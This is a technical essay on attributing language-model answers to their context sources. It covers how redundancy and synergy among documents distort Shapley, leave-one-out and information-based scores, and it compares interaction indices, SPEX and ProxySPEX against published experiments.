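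With near-copies, whichever document came first got the higher score. With complementary documents, every method identified both, and the first again scored slightly higher. In the two-step questions, the document with the final answer scored far above the document that leads to it, regardless of which came first. The researchers averaged the normalized scores over the two-step questions and found the same gap on all three models they tested. They report no such average for near-copies or complementary documents, so the evidence for those is one printed example each and their statement that the pattern is consistent.

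They interpret the first result as position bias and the last as a failure to credit a document the answer depends on. I think that both patterns come mostly from the choice of the value function v, and that the methods reported them correctly.

### The first copy and the wording of the answer

Mistral's answer to the greeting question copies the wording of whichever document comes first. When A is first, the answer describes "touching elbows while saying" the phrase, and when B is first, it describes "the elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase". Since v measures the probability of the response's exact words, the copied document supports the response better than the other one.

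Position can't directly explain the gap between the copies' exact scores. The gap averages the changes in v when one copy replaces the other, so each comparison is between two prompts that each contain only one copy. Because the copies had the first two places, the remaining copy always comes first, whether it is A or B. Only the text can therefore make a difference, unless the prompt numbers its documents and keeps the old numbers after a deletion.

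Swapping the two documents but keeping the original answer would therefore leave the exact gap between their scores unchanged. The order matters earlier, when the model writes the answer and, in this example, follows the wording of the first document.

Suppose the fact itself raises the log-probability of the response by 20, and the matching wording raises it by another 5. The copied document alone then raises it by 25, the other document alone by 20, and both together by 25. Their Shapley values are 15 and 10, and their leave-one-out scores are 5 and 0. This gap is useful for finding which text the model paraphrased, but not for finding where the fact came from. A judge that grades the meaning of newly generated answers would be better for the second purpose, because under that v both documents would get about the same score.

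Testing for a real position effect would require a different arrangement, such as placing two identical copies of a document first and last. Removing one copy would leave the other either before or after the irrelevant documents, and any difference between the copies' scores would have to come from position.

### The document with the final answer

If only A and B affect v, the gap between their Shapley values has a simple form:

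φ_B − φ_A = v({B}) − v({A})

The same equation holds for Banzhaf values and leave-one-out scores. In a purely synergistic pair, each document has zero value alone, so the two get equal scores. A higher score for the salary document therefore shows that it supports the response better by itself, not that Shapley values mishandle synergy.

The printed example explains why the salary document does so well alone. Mistral's answer names the most popular actor, Lyra Vael, and then gives her salary. The salary document also contains her name, and neither of the two irrelevant documents printed for this question names another actor, so a model with only the salary document can guess whom the question means. Once the name is in the response, the model needs only the salary document for the rest, so the earlier part of the sentence hides what the later part depends on.

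Suppose the name raises the log-probability by 6 if either document is present, and the salary raises it by 10 if B is present:

| Documents in the prompt | Name | Salary | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (most popular actor) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B (salary) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| A, B | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The Shapley values are 3 for A and 13 for B, and the leave-one-out scores are 0 and 10. Although the question requires two steps, the only interaction in v is a redundancy of −6, which arises because both documents supply the name. Real values would be less clean, but a two-step question does not necessarily produce a synergistic v.

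A better test would include decoys. In the Suvsambil example, one document gives the weather in another city, Tentak, so the correct answer depends on which city is the capital. Suppose the response is just "sunny", the prompt always includes the Tentak document, and the model is equally likely to use either weather report when the document naming the capital is missing. Suppose also that the log-odds of the response are −3 without the Savrak report, 0 with it, and +3 when the document naming the capital is also present. The Shapley values are 1.5 for the document naming the capital and 4.5 for the Savrak report. With nine decoy cities instead of one, the Savrak report alone would give "sunny" a one-in-ten chance, or log-odds of about −2.2, and the Shapley values would be about 2.6 and 3.4. They approach equality only as the Savrak report becomes useless without the document naming the capital.

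Nematov and colleagues write that an ideal method should give both documents high scores. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to show which documents a reader needs to verify the answer, since nobody can confirm that 50 million is the right salary without knowing who the most popular actor is. But they measured each document's influence on the probability of a fixed sentence, which is different from its support for the answer. Asking the model for a new answer from each subset of documents would come closer to measuring support, but a lucky guess from the salary document alone would still raise that document's score.

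### Complementary documents and copies

Nematov and colleagues also claim that the documents' utility values can't distinguish complementary documents from duplicates. In both cases, they saw a high value for one relevant document and a slightly lower value for the other. Their claim holds for the values of single documents, but v also includes the value of the pair, which does distinguish the two cases.

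Suppose each of two documents, A and B, raises v by 6 when it is the only relevant one. If they are copies, both together also raise v by about 6. If they supply different parts of the answer, both together raise it by about 12. Four values of v are enough to distinguish these cases: v with no documents, with A alone, with B alone, and with both. The researchers had already computed these values to get the exact Shapley values, and lost the information only when they reduced them to one score per document.

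The complementary example is a weak test. In both orders, the printed answer to the question about the loom's two functions is that it "performs two functions". This names neither function and mostly repeats the question, so a model could produce it with little help from the documents. The scores can therefore explain only why the model wrote that empty sentence, not where it found the two functions. The judge gave Mistral a perfect score on the complementary questions, so either it accepted this answer or the paper prints only the first sentence of a longer one.

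Document B also begins with "It", which refers to the loom named in A. Ablating A leaves a statement about an unnamed object, so B depends on A for more than half of the answer. Writing the name into both documents would fix this. In the example the paper uses to define complementarity, each document already identifies its subject by name, one a star-navigator and the other a guard.

### Scoring only what the rest of the prompt lacks

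A different response to redundancy is to give credit only for information that no other source provides. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score of this kind, which they call RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation). They split the whole prompt into units, including instructions, retrieved passages and the question itself. The score of a unit Cᵢ is its conditional mutual information with the model's output T, as a share of the total:

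Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other units)

RISE(Cᵢ) = Δᵢ / Σⱼ Δⱼ

The first line measures how much someone would learn about the output from reading Cᵢ if they already knew the rest of the prompt. It is an average over many possible prompts, because nothing is uncertain in a single fixed prompt. In practice, the method has to estimate it from a collection of prompts or replace it with a simpler quantity.

The paper proves that RISE gives two exact copies of a source scores of zero, since neither adds anything to the other. Repetition therefore can't raise a source's importance, but RISE, like leave-one-out, can remove the source from the explanation.

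The result about copies conflicts with another result in the paper, which states that adding a redundant unit leaves every original unit's score unchanged. If a prompt has one useful passage and a copy of it is added, the copy is redundant given the original prompt, so the passage should keep its score. But by the result about copies, its score becomes zero. The other result can hold only for additions that leave each existing unit's unique contribution intact.

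The paper illustrates the idea with someone asking the way to a café. A and B both say to go straight for two blocks and turn left, C says to take the second right, and the person turns left. According to the paper, A should get most of the credit and B and C almost none. If we put the three pieces of advice in a prompt, the paper's formula can give a very different result. A and B both get zero because they repeat each other. C's advice probably makes the model less sure of turning left. Suppose the probability of "left" is 0.95 without C and 0.80 with it. If we use deletion as a stand-in for the conditional information, C contributes about 0.2 bits and therefore gets 100% of the credit for the left turn, even though C advised turning right.

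Information measures are never negative, so they show that a contradictory document changed the output but not in which direction. Shapley and leave-one-out scores keep the sign, so a contradictory document such as C would score below zero.

Sengupta and colleagues also describe a way to shorten prompts by keeping the most recent part and adding the K older units that provide the most information beyond it. Copies cause the opposite problem here, because the method compares each unit with the recent text and not with the other older units. Two copies of a useful passage therefore get the same high score, and both can be selected, using up two of the K places. Choosing one unit at a time and recalculating the scores after each choice would avoid this.

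### What the duplication tests found

The experiments mainly tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Sengupta and colleagues repeated instructions, paraphrased them, reordered the prompt and added overlapping passages. They kept only cases where the model's output stayed the same, and counted any change in the scores as instability.

That standard seems questionable to me. Adding a copy can change what the answer depends on without changing the answer, because removing the original no longer has any effect. A method that measures the effect of removal should therefore give a different score once the copy is added. The model may also become much less certain while its most likely answer stays the same.

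On 20 examples, the main results were:

| Method | Rank correlation across prompt versions | Overlap of top five units | Splitting of credit between duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Lower is better in the last column. Attention does better than RISE on these figures, although the paper describes RISE as better than its baselines at suppressing redundancy. RISE also has the least stable rankings, which the paper attributes to a deliberate shift of credit away from repeated units. An appendix reports very different numbers for RISE, with splitting scores between 0.06 and 0.10 and rank correlations of about 0.7. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

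A second test used 30 prompts with overlapping passages. It measured how evenly each method split credit between the overlapping passages, and whether removing the two highest-scoring units hurt the answer more than removing the two lowest-scoring ones. Attention had a splitting index of 0.84 and RISE 0.01. Removing the top units also hurt the answer more under RISE's ranking than under attention's. But leave-one-out had the same printed figures as RISE on both measures, including the standard deviations. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer RISE to leave-one-out, and the two may have been the same calculation.

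The paper's other main example compares a faster version, RISE-Lite, with deletion on a prompt that includes the user's question as a unit. Deletion gives the question 92% of the credit, and RISE-Lite gives it almost none. The paper argues that deletion credits the question for being necessary rather than informative. But if several passages could answer different questions, the question provides a lot of information that the passages don't, so its conditional information should be high. A score near zero suggests that RISE-Lite, which can work from stored representations without running the model again, is measuring something other than the quantity in the definition. For context attribution, a practical solution is to keep the question in every ablation, as ContextCite and the Shapley methods do.

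### How much overlap ordinary text contains

Constructed examples show how dependence affects the scores, but not how common it is. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) measured it in student essays in which annotators had marked the claims and their supporting premises. They calculated how much each premise alone, and all of them together, raised the log-probability of the claim under Llama 3.2 3B. This is the same kind of v as in context attribution, except that a student wrote the response.

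For the 325 claims with exactly two premises, they report an average synergy of 0.32 bits per token and an average redundancy of 0.63. They describe the synergy as evidence that two premises together provide more than the sum of their separate contributions. Their definitions don't support that. Redundancy is the smaller of the two separate effects, and it follows that

synergy = joint effect − larger separate effect

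So a positive synergy means only that two premises together have a larger effect than the better one alone, which is also true of documents whose effects add. In one of the paper's examples, two premises support the claim that dancing is important in every culture. They raise its log-probability by 3.76 and 3.86 bits per token separately, and by 4.74 together. The paper's measure gives a synergy of 0.88, although the joint effect is almost 3 bits per token below the sum of the separate effects.

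A second measure in the paper, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is what we need for additive scores. With two premises, it is the same as the interaction, or Harsanyi dividend, of the pair. It was negative on average for every number of premises. The sums in this table follow from the paper's averages:

| Premises | Claims | Joint effect (bits per token) | Sum of separate effects | Claims where the joint effect exceeds the sum |
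|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 | 1.46 | 1.80 | 32% |
| 3 | 307 | 1.71 | 2.58 | 27% |
| 4 | 159 | 1.92 | 3.33 | 24% |

Adding up the separate effects of the premises overstates their joint effect by 23% with two premises, 51% with three and 73% with four. Redundancy is therefore the more common relation in these essays, but about a third of the pairs are synergistic. A method that corrected only for redundancy would make the estimates for those pairs worse.

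Goodall and colleagues conclude that extra premises bring increasingly overlapping evidence. Part of the increase comes from the number of pairs, which rises from one with two premises to three with three and six with four. The shortfall per pair drops from 0.34 to 0.29 to 0.24 bits per token, so these results don't suggest that individual pairs overlap more in longer lists. The total shortfall still grows, and the total is what matters to someone who adds up scores.

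Premises that support the same claim had far more redundancy than random premises from other essays (0.63 compared with 0.12). But redundancy was only weakly correlated with the similarity of the two premises' sentence embeddings (0.23), so similarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in redundancy between pairs. This is a problem for methods such as Cluster Shapley, which use embeddings to decide which documents to treat as one. Near-copies should be easier to detect, but two premises can support a claim in the same way without resembling each other.

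The main effects also appeared with Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Some of the measured redundancy may come from the log-probability scale. The essays may also understate the problem for search, because a student chooses premises that add to each other, whereas a retriever returns whatever matches the query. Using smaller sources introduces further dependence between them, one of the two explanations Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave for ContextCite's lower LDS on single words.

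### Overlap in retrieved documents

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-E*, studied retrieved documents directly but didn't measure how much they overlap. They estimated Shapley values for ten documents per question and compared the ranking with the retriever's. They dropped one step of Kernel SHAP because they think it assumes independent documents, which is unrealistic for documents retrieved for the same query. But when the method deletes documents, the regression returns Shapley values no matter how much the documents overlap.

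They found that models use documents in an almost binary way. A few relevant documents get high scores, and the others' scores cluster around half of an equal share. This sparsity is encouraging for linear surrogates, but it doesn't show whether the few relevant documents repeat each other.

They also counted how often the retriever's top document fell outside the three most influential ones, and called this "wasted retrieval". It happened for 41% to 78% of questions on PopQA, a set of questions about single facts, depending on the retriever and the model. A random ranking of ten documents would give 70%. The range was 16% to 41% on QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers.

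Redundancy would produce a difference in this direction. If five retrieved documents state the same fact, their scores are nearly equal, and small differences in wording decide which three rank highest. The retriever's first choice would then often fall outside the top three even if the model could have answered from it alone. Another explanation is that the models could already answer many of the PopQA questions without the documents, which would leave all ten with small and noisy scores. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but removing every document that states the answer would help. If the answer's probability falls sharply, the model was relying on those documents as a group, and if it hardly changes, the model could probably answer without them.

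The January 2026 version of the paper reported that Llama 3.1 8B favoured early documents even after the researchers shuffled them. The current version finds no such preference in the models tested and attributes this to the short prompts, whose documents average 50 to 90 words. Nematov and colleagues also used short documents, so this finding is consistent with the explanation that their first copy scored higher because of its wording rather than its position. Position may well matter more in longer prompts, where two copies far apart could affect v differently even if their text is identical.

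## Scoring interactions and groups of sources

Scoring sets of sources as well as single ones keeps the information that one score per source loses. The Harsanyi dividends from the uniqueness proof already do this. Machine-learning papers usually call them Möbius terms, after the transform that computes them directly from v:

m(T) = Σ_{U ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T| − |U|} v(U)

In the weather example, only three subsets have a nonzero v, so the term for all three documents is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6. The other nonzero terms are +6 for A with C and +6 for B with C. Dividing each term equally among the documents in its subset gives Shapley values of 1, 1 and 4 for A, B and C, as before.

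The terms reproduce v exactly but are easy to misread. A and B are copies, yet their pairwise term is 0 because neither affects the answer without C. Their redundancy appears only in the −6 for all three documents, and that number doesn't show which two are the copies. A Möbius term describes what a set adds when all other sources are absent, and users rarely care about that case.

### Averaging a pair's effect over contexts

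The interaction of two sources i and j can instead be measured when some set T of other sources is already in the prompt:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The result is positive if the two sources add more together than they do separately, and negative if they add less. The pairwise Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets T:

I(i, j) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i, j}} [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

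As in the Shapley value, every size of T has the same total weight. With three documents, T is either empty or contains the one remaining document, and each case has weight 1/2.

| Pair | Δ with the third document absent | Δ with it present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 6 | 0 | +3 |
| B and C | 6 | 0 | +3 |
| A and B | 0 | −6 | −3 |

Positive scores indicate synergy and negative scores indicate redundancy, so this table describes the documents correctly. C works with either weather report, and the two reports can replace each other.

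The index also distinguishes between prompts that have the same Shapley and Banzhaf values. In the mirror image of the weather example, where C alone or A with B is enough, every pairwise score changes sign, to −3, −3 and +3. The same sign change occurs between every v and its mirror image.

The pairwise score for A and C also equals A's Shapley value when C is always in the prompt minus A's Shapley value when C is always absent. With C present, A and B are interchangeable and share 6, so A gets 3. Without C, A gets 0, so the difference is the +3 in the table.

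### What the competing indices keep

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compares several ways of extending the Shapley value to sets. The linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms extend naturally to interactions, but they no longer determine a unique index once pairs also get scores, so each index needs a further condition.

The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency. Its scores for single sources are the ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the whole rise in v, so adding the pairwise scores generally gives a different total. The index instead satisfies a recursive axiom, which relates the pairwise score for A and C to A's scores with and without C.

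The Shapley-Taylor index keeps efficiency. When the largest sets it scores are pairs, it divides the Möbius term of each larger set equally among the pairs in that set, and each single source's score equals its own Möbius term. In the weather example, it splits the −6 for all three documents equally, adding −2 to each pair's score. Tsai and colleagues object that this rule favours the largest scored sets at the expense of the smaller ones.

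The Faith-Shap index keeps efficiency and comes from a regression. Like Kernel SHAP, the regression uses Kernel SHAP's weights and fits the empty and full prompts exactly, but its surrogate has a term for each pair of sources as well as each source. Faith-Shap is provably the only index that both solves a regression of this kind and satisfies the four axioms.

| Scores | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | Sum | RMSE when added up |
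|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius terms, without the triple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Shapley interaction | 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2.12 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1.22 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.87 |

The last column gives the error over all eight subsets when the scores inside a subset are used to predict v. The Shapley values alone had an error of 1.73. Leaving out the triple makes the error larger, because the two remaining terms add up to 12 for the full prompt. Fitting the pairs by regression halves the error. An equal-weight version, Faith-Banzhaf, reduces it to 0.75 and explains 93% of the variance in v, compared with 73% for the best linear surrogate.

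Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor scores depend on the size of the largest set that gets a score. If triples are scored too, both indices return the Möbius terms in this example, and the score for A with B changes from −3 under Faith-Shap, or −2 under Shapley-Taylor, to 0. Tsai and colleagues want an index to adapt to this limit, which makes sense for a surrogate that should predict as well as its size permits. The Shapley interaction index is better for someone who only wants to know whether two documents duplicate each other, because its pairwise scores don't change when triples are added.

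### Searching for a few strong interactions

Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, and the ablations needed for exact Shapley values are enough to compute all of these indices exactly. An article of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples, which is too many for most users to test. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the strong interactions without listing every candidate. It assumes that only a few interactions are large and that these involve few sources.

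Their surrogate uses the Fourier representation of v:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} F(T)

Each set T contributes +F(T) if the prompt contains an even number of its members and −F(T) if it contains an odd number. For a single source, F is minus half the Banzhaf value. All the indices above can be calculated from F, so the choice of representation mainly affects how well the search works. A Möbius term for five sources adds and subtracts 32 values of v, which turns independent errors of size 1 into an error of about 5.7. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so independent errors shrink.

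The method chooses its subsets so that the large coefficients are easy to isolate:

1. Draw eight random groups of sources and treat each group as a switch. A source is present when an odd number of the switches that control it are on. The eight switches have 256 settings, and the model runs on each of the resulting prompts.
2. Take the Fourier transform of these 256 values. This sorts all the coefficients of v into 256 bins and gives the sum of each bin. If few coefficients are large, most of them are the only large one in their bin.
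3. To identify the set behind a large coefficient, run the 256 prompts again with the presence of some chosen sources reversed. The coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of those sources. Each repetition therefore gives one yes-or-no fact about the set.
4. Do all this for three independent draws of switches. When the method identifies a coefficient, it subtracts it from the bins of all three, which can leave another coefficient alone in its bin.

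An error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication determines which sources to reverse. For 98 sentences, 40 repetitions are enough to identify a set, as long as its size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. Together with the original run, these repetitions require 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls. ContextCite used 32 calls on an article of the same length. A smaller version of SPEX with four switches needs 1,968.

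Kang and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA with Llama-3.2-3B, using sentences as sources and hiding them behind placeholder tokens. They measured R², the share of the variance in v that a surrogate explains, on 10,000 random ablations per question. The linear, pair and triple models in this table are fits with equal weight on every subset:

| Sentences in the context | Linear | With pairs | With pairs and triples | SPEX |
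|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |

Even the best linear fit leaves about half the variance unexplained on these questions. ContextCite's LDS values on the same dataset look much better, but they reflect only the order of the predictions.

SPEX improves on the linear fit at every length. It has a clear advantage over surrogates with pairs or triples only for the shortest contexts, where its budget of up to 21,504 calls would cover every subset of 14 sentences. SPEX should be most useful for contexts of 64 sentences or more, but there the comparison omits the most informative baseline, a pairwise model, because the researchers considered it too slow. A penalized regression on 98 sentences and 4,753 pairs is large but manageable with 31,488 samples.

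On DROP, with single words as sources, R² rose from 0.43 to 0.67 for passages of 128 to 255 words, but only from 0.44 to 0.48 for passages twice as long. Kernel SHAP often had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than predicting the average for every ablation. Part of this poor fit must be estimation error, since exact Shapley values reach an R² of 0.64 in the weather example.

HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions contained more labelled sentences than those of third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. In one context of 128 sentences, its strongest interaction among three sources consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. This suggests that SPEX can help identify which passages the model combined, although the labels record the sentences a person needs, which may differ from those the model used.

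### Fewer calls when interactions are nested

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the amount of computation by also assuming that strong interactions are nested. If three sources together have a large Fourier coefficient, the pairs among them and the individual sources probably do too.

The evidence for this assumption comes from movie reviews and captioned images. The researchers took each of the strongest interactions, left out one member at a time, and found that the smaller set was also among the strongest in more than 80% of cases. Both models tested, DistilBERT and CLIP, score their input instead of generating text, so the result doesn't directly support the assumption for answers written from documents.

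There is still reason to expect the assumption to hold there. If a model needs all three of its documents, every subset of the three has a Fourier coefficient of the same size, and the same is true if any one of the three suffices. Pure synergy and pure redundancy are therefore both nested. The assumption fails when several sources matter jointly but no smaller set of them does, which seldom happens with ordinary documents. The method did badly in simulations with ten random interactions of five sources each and no smaller interactions.

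ProxySPEX runs the model on uniformly random subsets of the sources and fits gradient boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. A tree splits on one source and then splits again within each branch, which suits nested interactions. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly from their structure, without calling the model again. About 200 of these coefficients predict as well as the full set.

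The number of calls is between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n, or about 1,300 to 5,200 for 98 sentences. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX with about a tenth of the calls and explains the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO across four datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP. As the number of calls grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped. The paper lists the HotpotQA model as Llama-3.1-8B in its main text and Llama-3.2-3B in an appendix, so it's unclear whether its results and SPEX's are for the same model.

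The fitted surrogate can also be used to find the most damaging group of sources to remove. In the earlier case of document X and the duplicates A and B, no ranking could be right for both one and two removals. A surrogate with Möbius terms of 3 for X, 4 for A, 4 for B and −4 for the pair A and B gets both right. ProxySPEX searches for the best group with an integer program, a standard optimization over yes-or-no choices, in which the term for a set counts only if all its members are still present. Removing the groups it found changed the output over 20% more than removing the groups LASSO chose. Finding such groups is the most practical advantage of an interaction model, because one more ablation can check the result.

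### Planted evidence in a text classifier

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested whether such scores identify redundancy when the right answer is known. The model, Laya, is a classifier that reads a short text and gives a probability to each of several options. Brom inserted five invented words into its training data. One word determined a label by itself, two were interchangeable signs of a second label, and the last two determined a third label only when they occurred together. Laya learned all three rules almost perfectly.

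However, it did not always represent them as planned. The Möbius terms had the expected pattern in every text with interchangeable words, but in only 35% to 38% of the texts with the self-sufficient word and 3% to 6% of those with the joint pair. Each word of the joint pair shifted the log-odds by a median of 2.4 by itself, though the joint term was much larger, at about 17. Brom therefore kept the planted answer as the standard only for redundancy.

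The test divided each text into at most eight words or phrases and ran the classifier on every subset of them. It rounded the probabilities to two decimals, as some commercial interfaces do. Each method then labeled the evidence as unique, redundant, synergic or none of these. Macro F1 is the average, across labels, of a score that combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Macro F1 |
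|---|---|
| Pairwise Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE, a hierarchical method for word interactions | 0.889 |
| Sign of the leave-one-out score minus the effect of the word alone | 0.773 |
| Exact Möbius terms, from unrounded probabilities | 0.632 |
| Bayesian model of words and pairs | 0.300 |

The Möbius terms did worse than the index although they used better data. As the weather example suggests, this may be because a pair's Möbius term describes an otherwise empty text, while the index averages over all the others. Brom suggests that the Bayesian model failed because of rounding. A probability reported as 1.00 means only that the log-odds are above about 5.3, so the model's estimates for the pairs may have been too uncertain to label any of them.

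The comparison in the third row takes few calls. For ten documents, it needs 22, one each for the full and empty prompts and two per document. A source that adds less to the full prompt than to an empty one is probably redundant with another source. But in the weather example, A adds 0 to the empty prompt because its synergy depends on C, which is absent, and 0 to the full prompt because it is redundant with B. The comparison would therefore miss that A and B are copies.

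These results apply only partly to generated text. The planted words were perfect substitutes in short texts, whereas two retrieved reports usually share some facts and differ in others, and an answer's log-probability also rises when its wording matches a report's. The test also doesn't show that the index can detect synergy. But users who run an open model have unrounded probabilities, so the problem that probably made the Bayesian model fail would be less severe.

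The same paper gives some support for modelling interactions only up to pairs. In four tests of Laya, a fitted model of single units and pairs explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variance over all subsets. SPEX's results on HotpotQA are less favourable. On the shortest contexts, the figure was 63% with pairs and 77% with triples added. Questions that combine facts from several documents may need larger sets than short requests to a classifier do.

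In the slides *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues conclude that Shapley interactions "could be a way forward". A natural next test would use the invented facts about Suvsambil. The pairwise index could be computed from the model calls the team had already made.

### Reading many terms

A surrogate with interactions is much harder to read than a list of scores. SPEX's surrogates for the longest HotpotQA contexts had 73 terms on average, and ProxySPEX keeps about 200. The terms are also not ordinary effects, because a Fourier coefficient depends on whether the number of sources present is odd or even. Converting them to Möbius terms makes them easier to interpret but magnifies errors, so an error of 0.1 in the coefficient of a triple becomes 0.8 in its Möbius term.

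The sign of an interaction term can also mislead. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to find training images that work together, and took a favourable Möbius term as evidence of synergy. But one of the top pairs was two pictures of birds that were redundant, because larger interactions involving the same images offset the pair's own term.

Redundancy is simple to describe but can take many terms to represent. Suppose ten documents each contain the whole answer, which is worth 6. The Möbius decomposition has 1,023 nonzero terms, one for every non-empty set, and each is +6 or −6. The Fourier representation has just as many, all too small to notice. Butler and colleagues also give a formula for OR terms, which count when at least one member of a set is present, and a single OR term of 6 covers all ten documents. In the weather example, the OR terms are 6 for C, 6 for A with B, and −6 for all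 three, so the two copies appear as a group. But none of these representations is compact for every kind of dependence, since three documents that are all needed take seven OR terms and only one Möbius term.

An explanation may also change when the model changes slightly. Brom compared two versions of Jev, a commercial classifier, that made the same decision on about 99% of texts. The word or phrase with the largest estimated effect differed between the versions in about 9% of the Portuguese texts and 10% of the English ones. Interaction scores combine more values of v than single scores do, so they are unlikely to be more stable. A user should check an important interaction score by ablation before relying on it.

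### Merging, removing and listing groups

A simpler report often answers the user's question. One way to simplify is to merge near-copies into a single source, as Cluster Shapley does using text embeddings. Four calls are then enough to describe the weather example completely. Negative interaction scores can guide the merging instead, because they show which documents substitute for each other in the model's behaviour, even if the texts don't look alike.

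Removing whole groups is just as direct. Testing the five highest-scoring sources singly and in pairs takes 16 calls, including one with the full prompt. If removing a pair causes a much larger loss than the two separate losses combined, as with A and B, each source can substitute for the other. Pairs aren't enough when there are three copies, because removing one or two has no effect, so suspected copies have to be removed all at once. Liaw and colleagues note that their gradient method can estimate the effect of removing each group, with the same guarantee as for single tokens, if the groups are fixed in advance.

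Kang and colleagues give an example where removing a group of words was informative. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and asked Llama-3.2-3B whether it's true that one should not pull the lever. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The last sentence of the problem is a remark about straining oneself. SPEX gave many of its words negative scores and found a strong interaction among three of them. Removing the whole sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, even though the remark is a further reason not to pull the lever.

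A third kind of report lists sets of sources instead of scoring them. A minimal sufficient set is enough to produce the answer, but stops being enough if any member is removed. Removing all of a minimal necessary set eliminates the answer, but removing only part of it does not.

| Structure | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weather example | A with C, B with C | C, A with B |
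| Three documents, all needed | one set of three | three sets of one |
| Ten documents, any one suffices | ten sets of one | one set of ten |
| Five facts, each in two documents | 32 sets of five | five sets of two |

Someone shortening a prompt needs only one sufficient set, while someone checking how much an answer depends on a publisher needs the necessary sets. When many facts are duplicated, the list of necessary sets is far shorter than the list of sufficient sets.

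Finding one sufficient set takes about one call per source. The procedure removes the sources one at a time and puts a source back if v falls below a chosen threshold. The result depends on the order, since removing A first leaves B and C, while removing B first leaves A and C. Finding every sufficient set can require an exhaustive search. The procedure also assumes that adding a source never lowers v, which fails if one document retracts another.

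Which sets count as sufficient also depends on the threshold. In the earlier example of two copies with different wording, the copied document raised the log-probability of the response by 25 and the other by 20. With a threshold of 18 either document is sufficient, but with a threshold of 22 only the copied one is. A list of sets doesn't show this difference, so it should include the value of v for each set.

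For ten documents, running all 1,024 subsets gives exact pairwise scores and both lists, with the same number of calls as exact Shapley values. For a long article, ProxySPEX needs 1,300 to 5,200 calls, which is hard to justify for an ordinary answer. It would take fewer calls to find the main sources with a few dozen random ablations, then use another dozen or two to remove suspected copies together and check whether the top sources suffice. This approach can miss an interaction among sources that all have low scores, and a full search is justified in that case.
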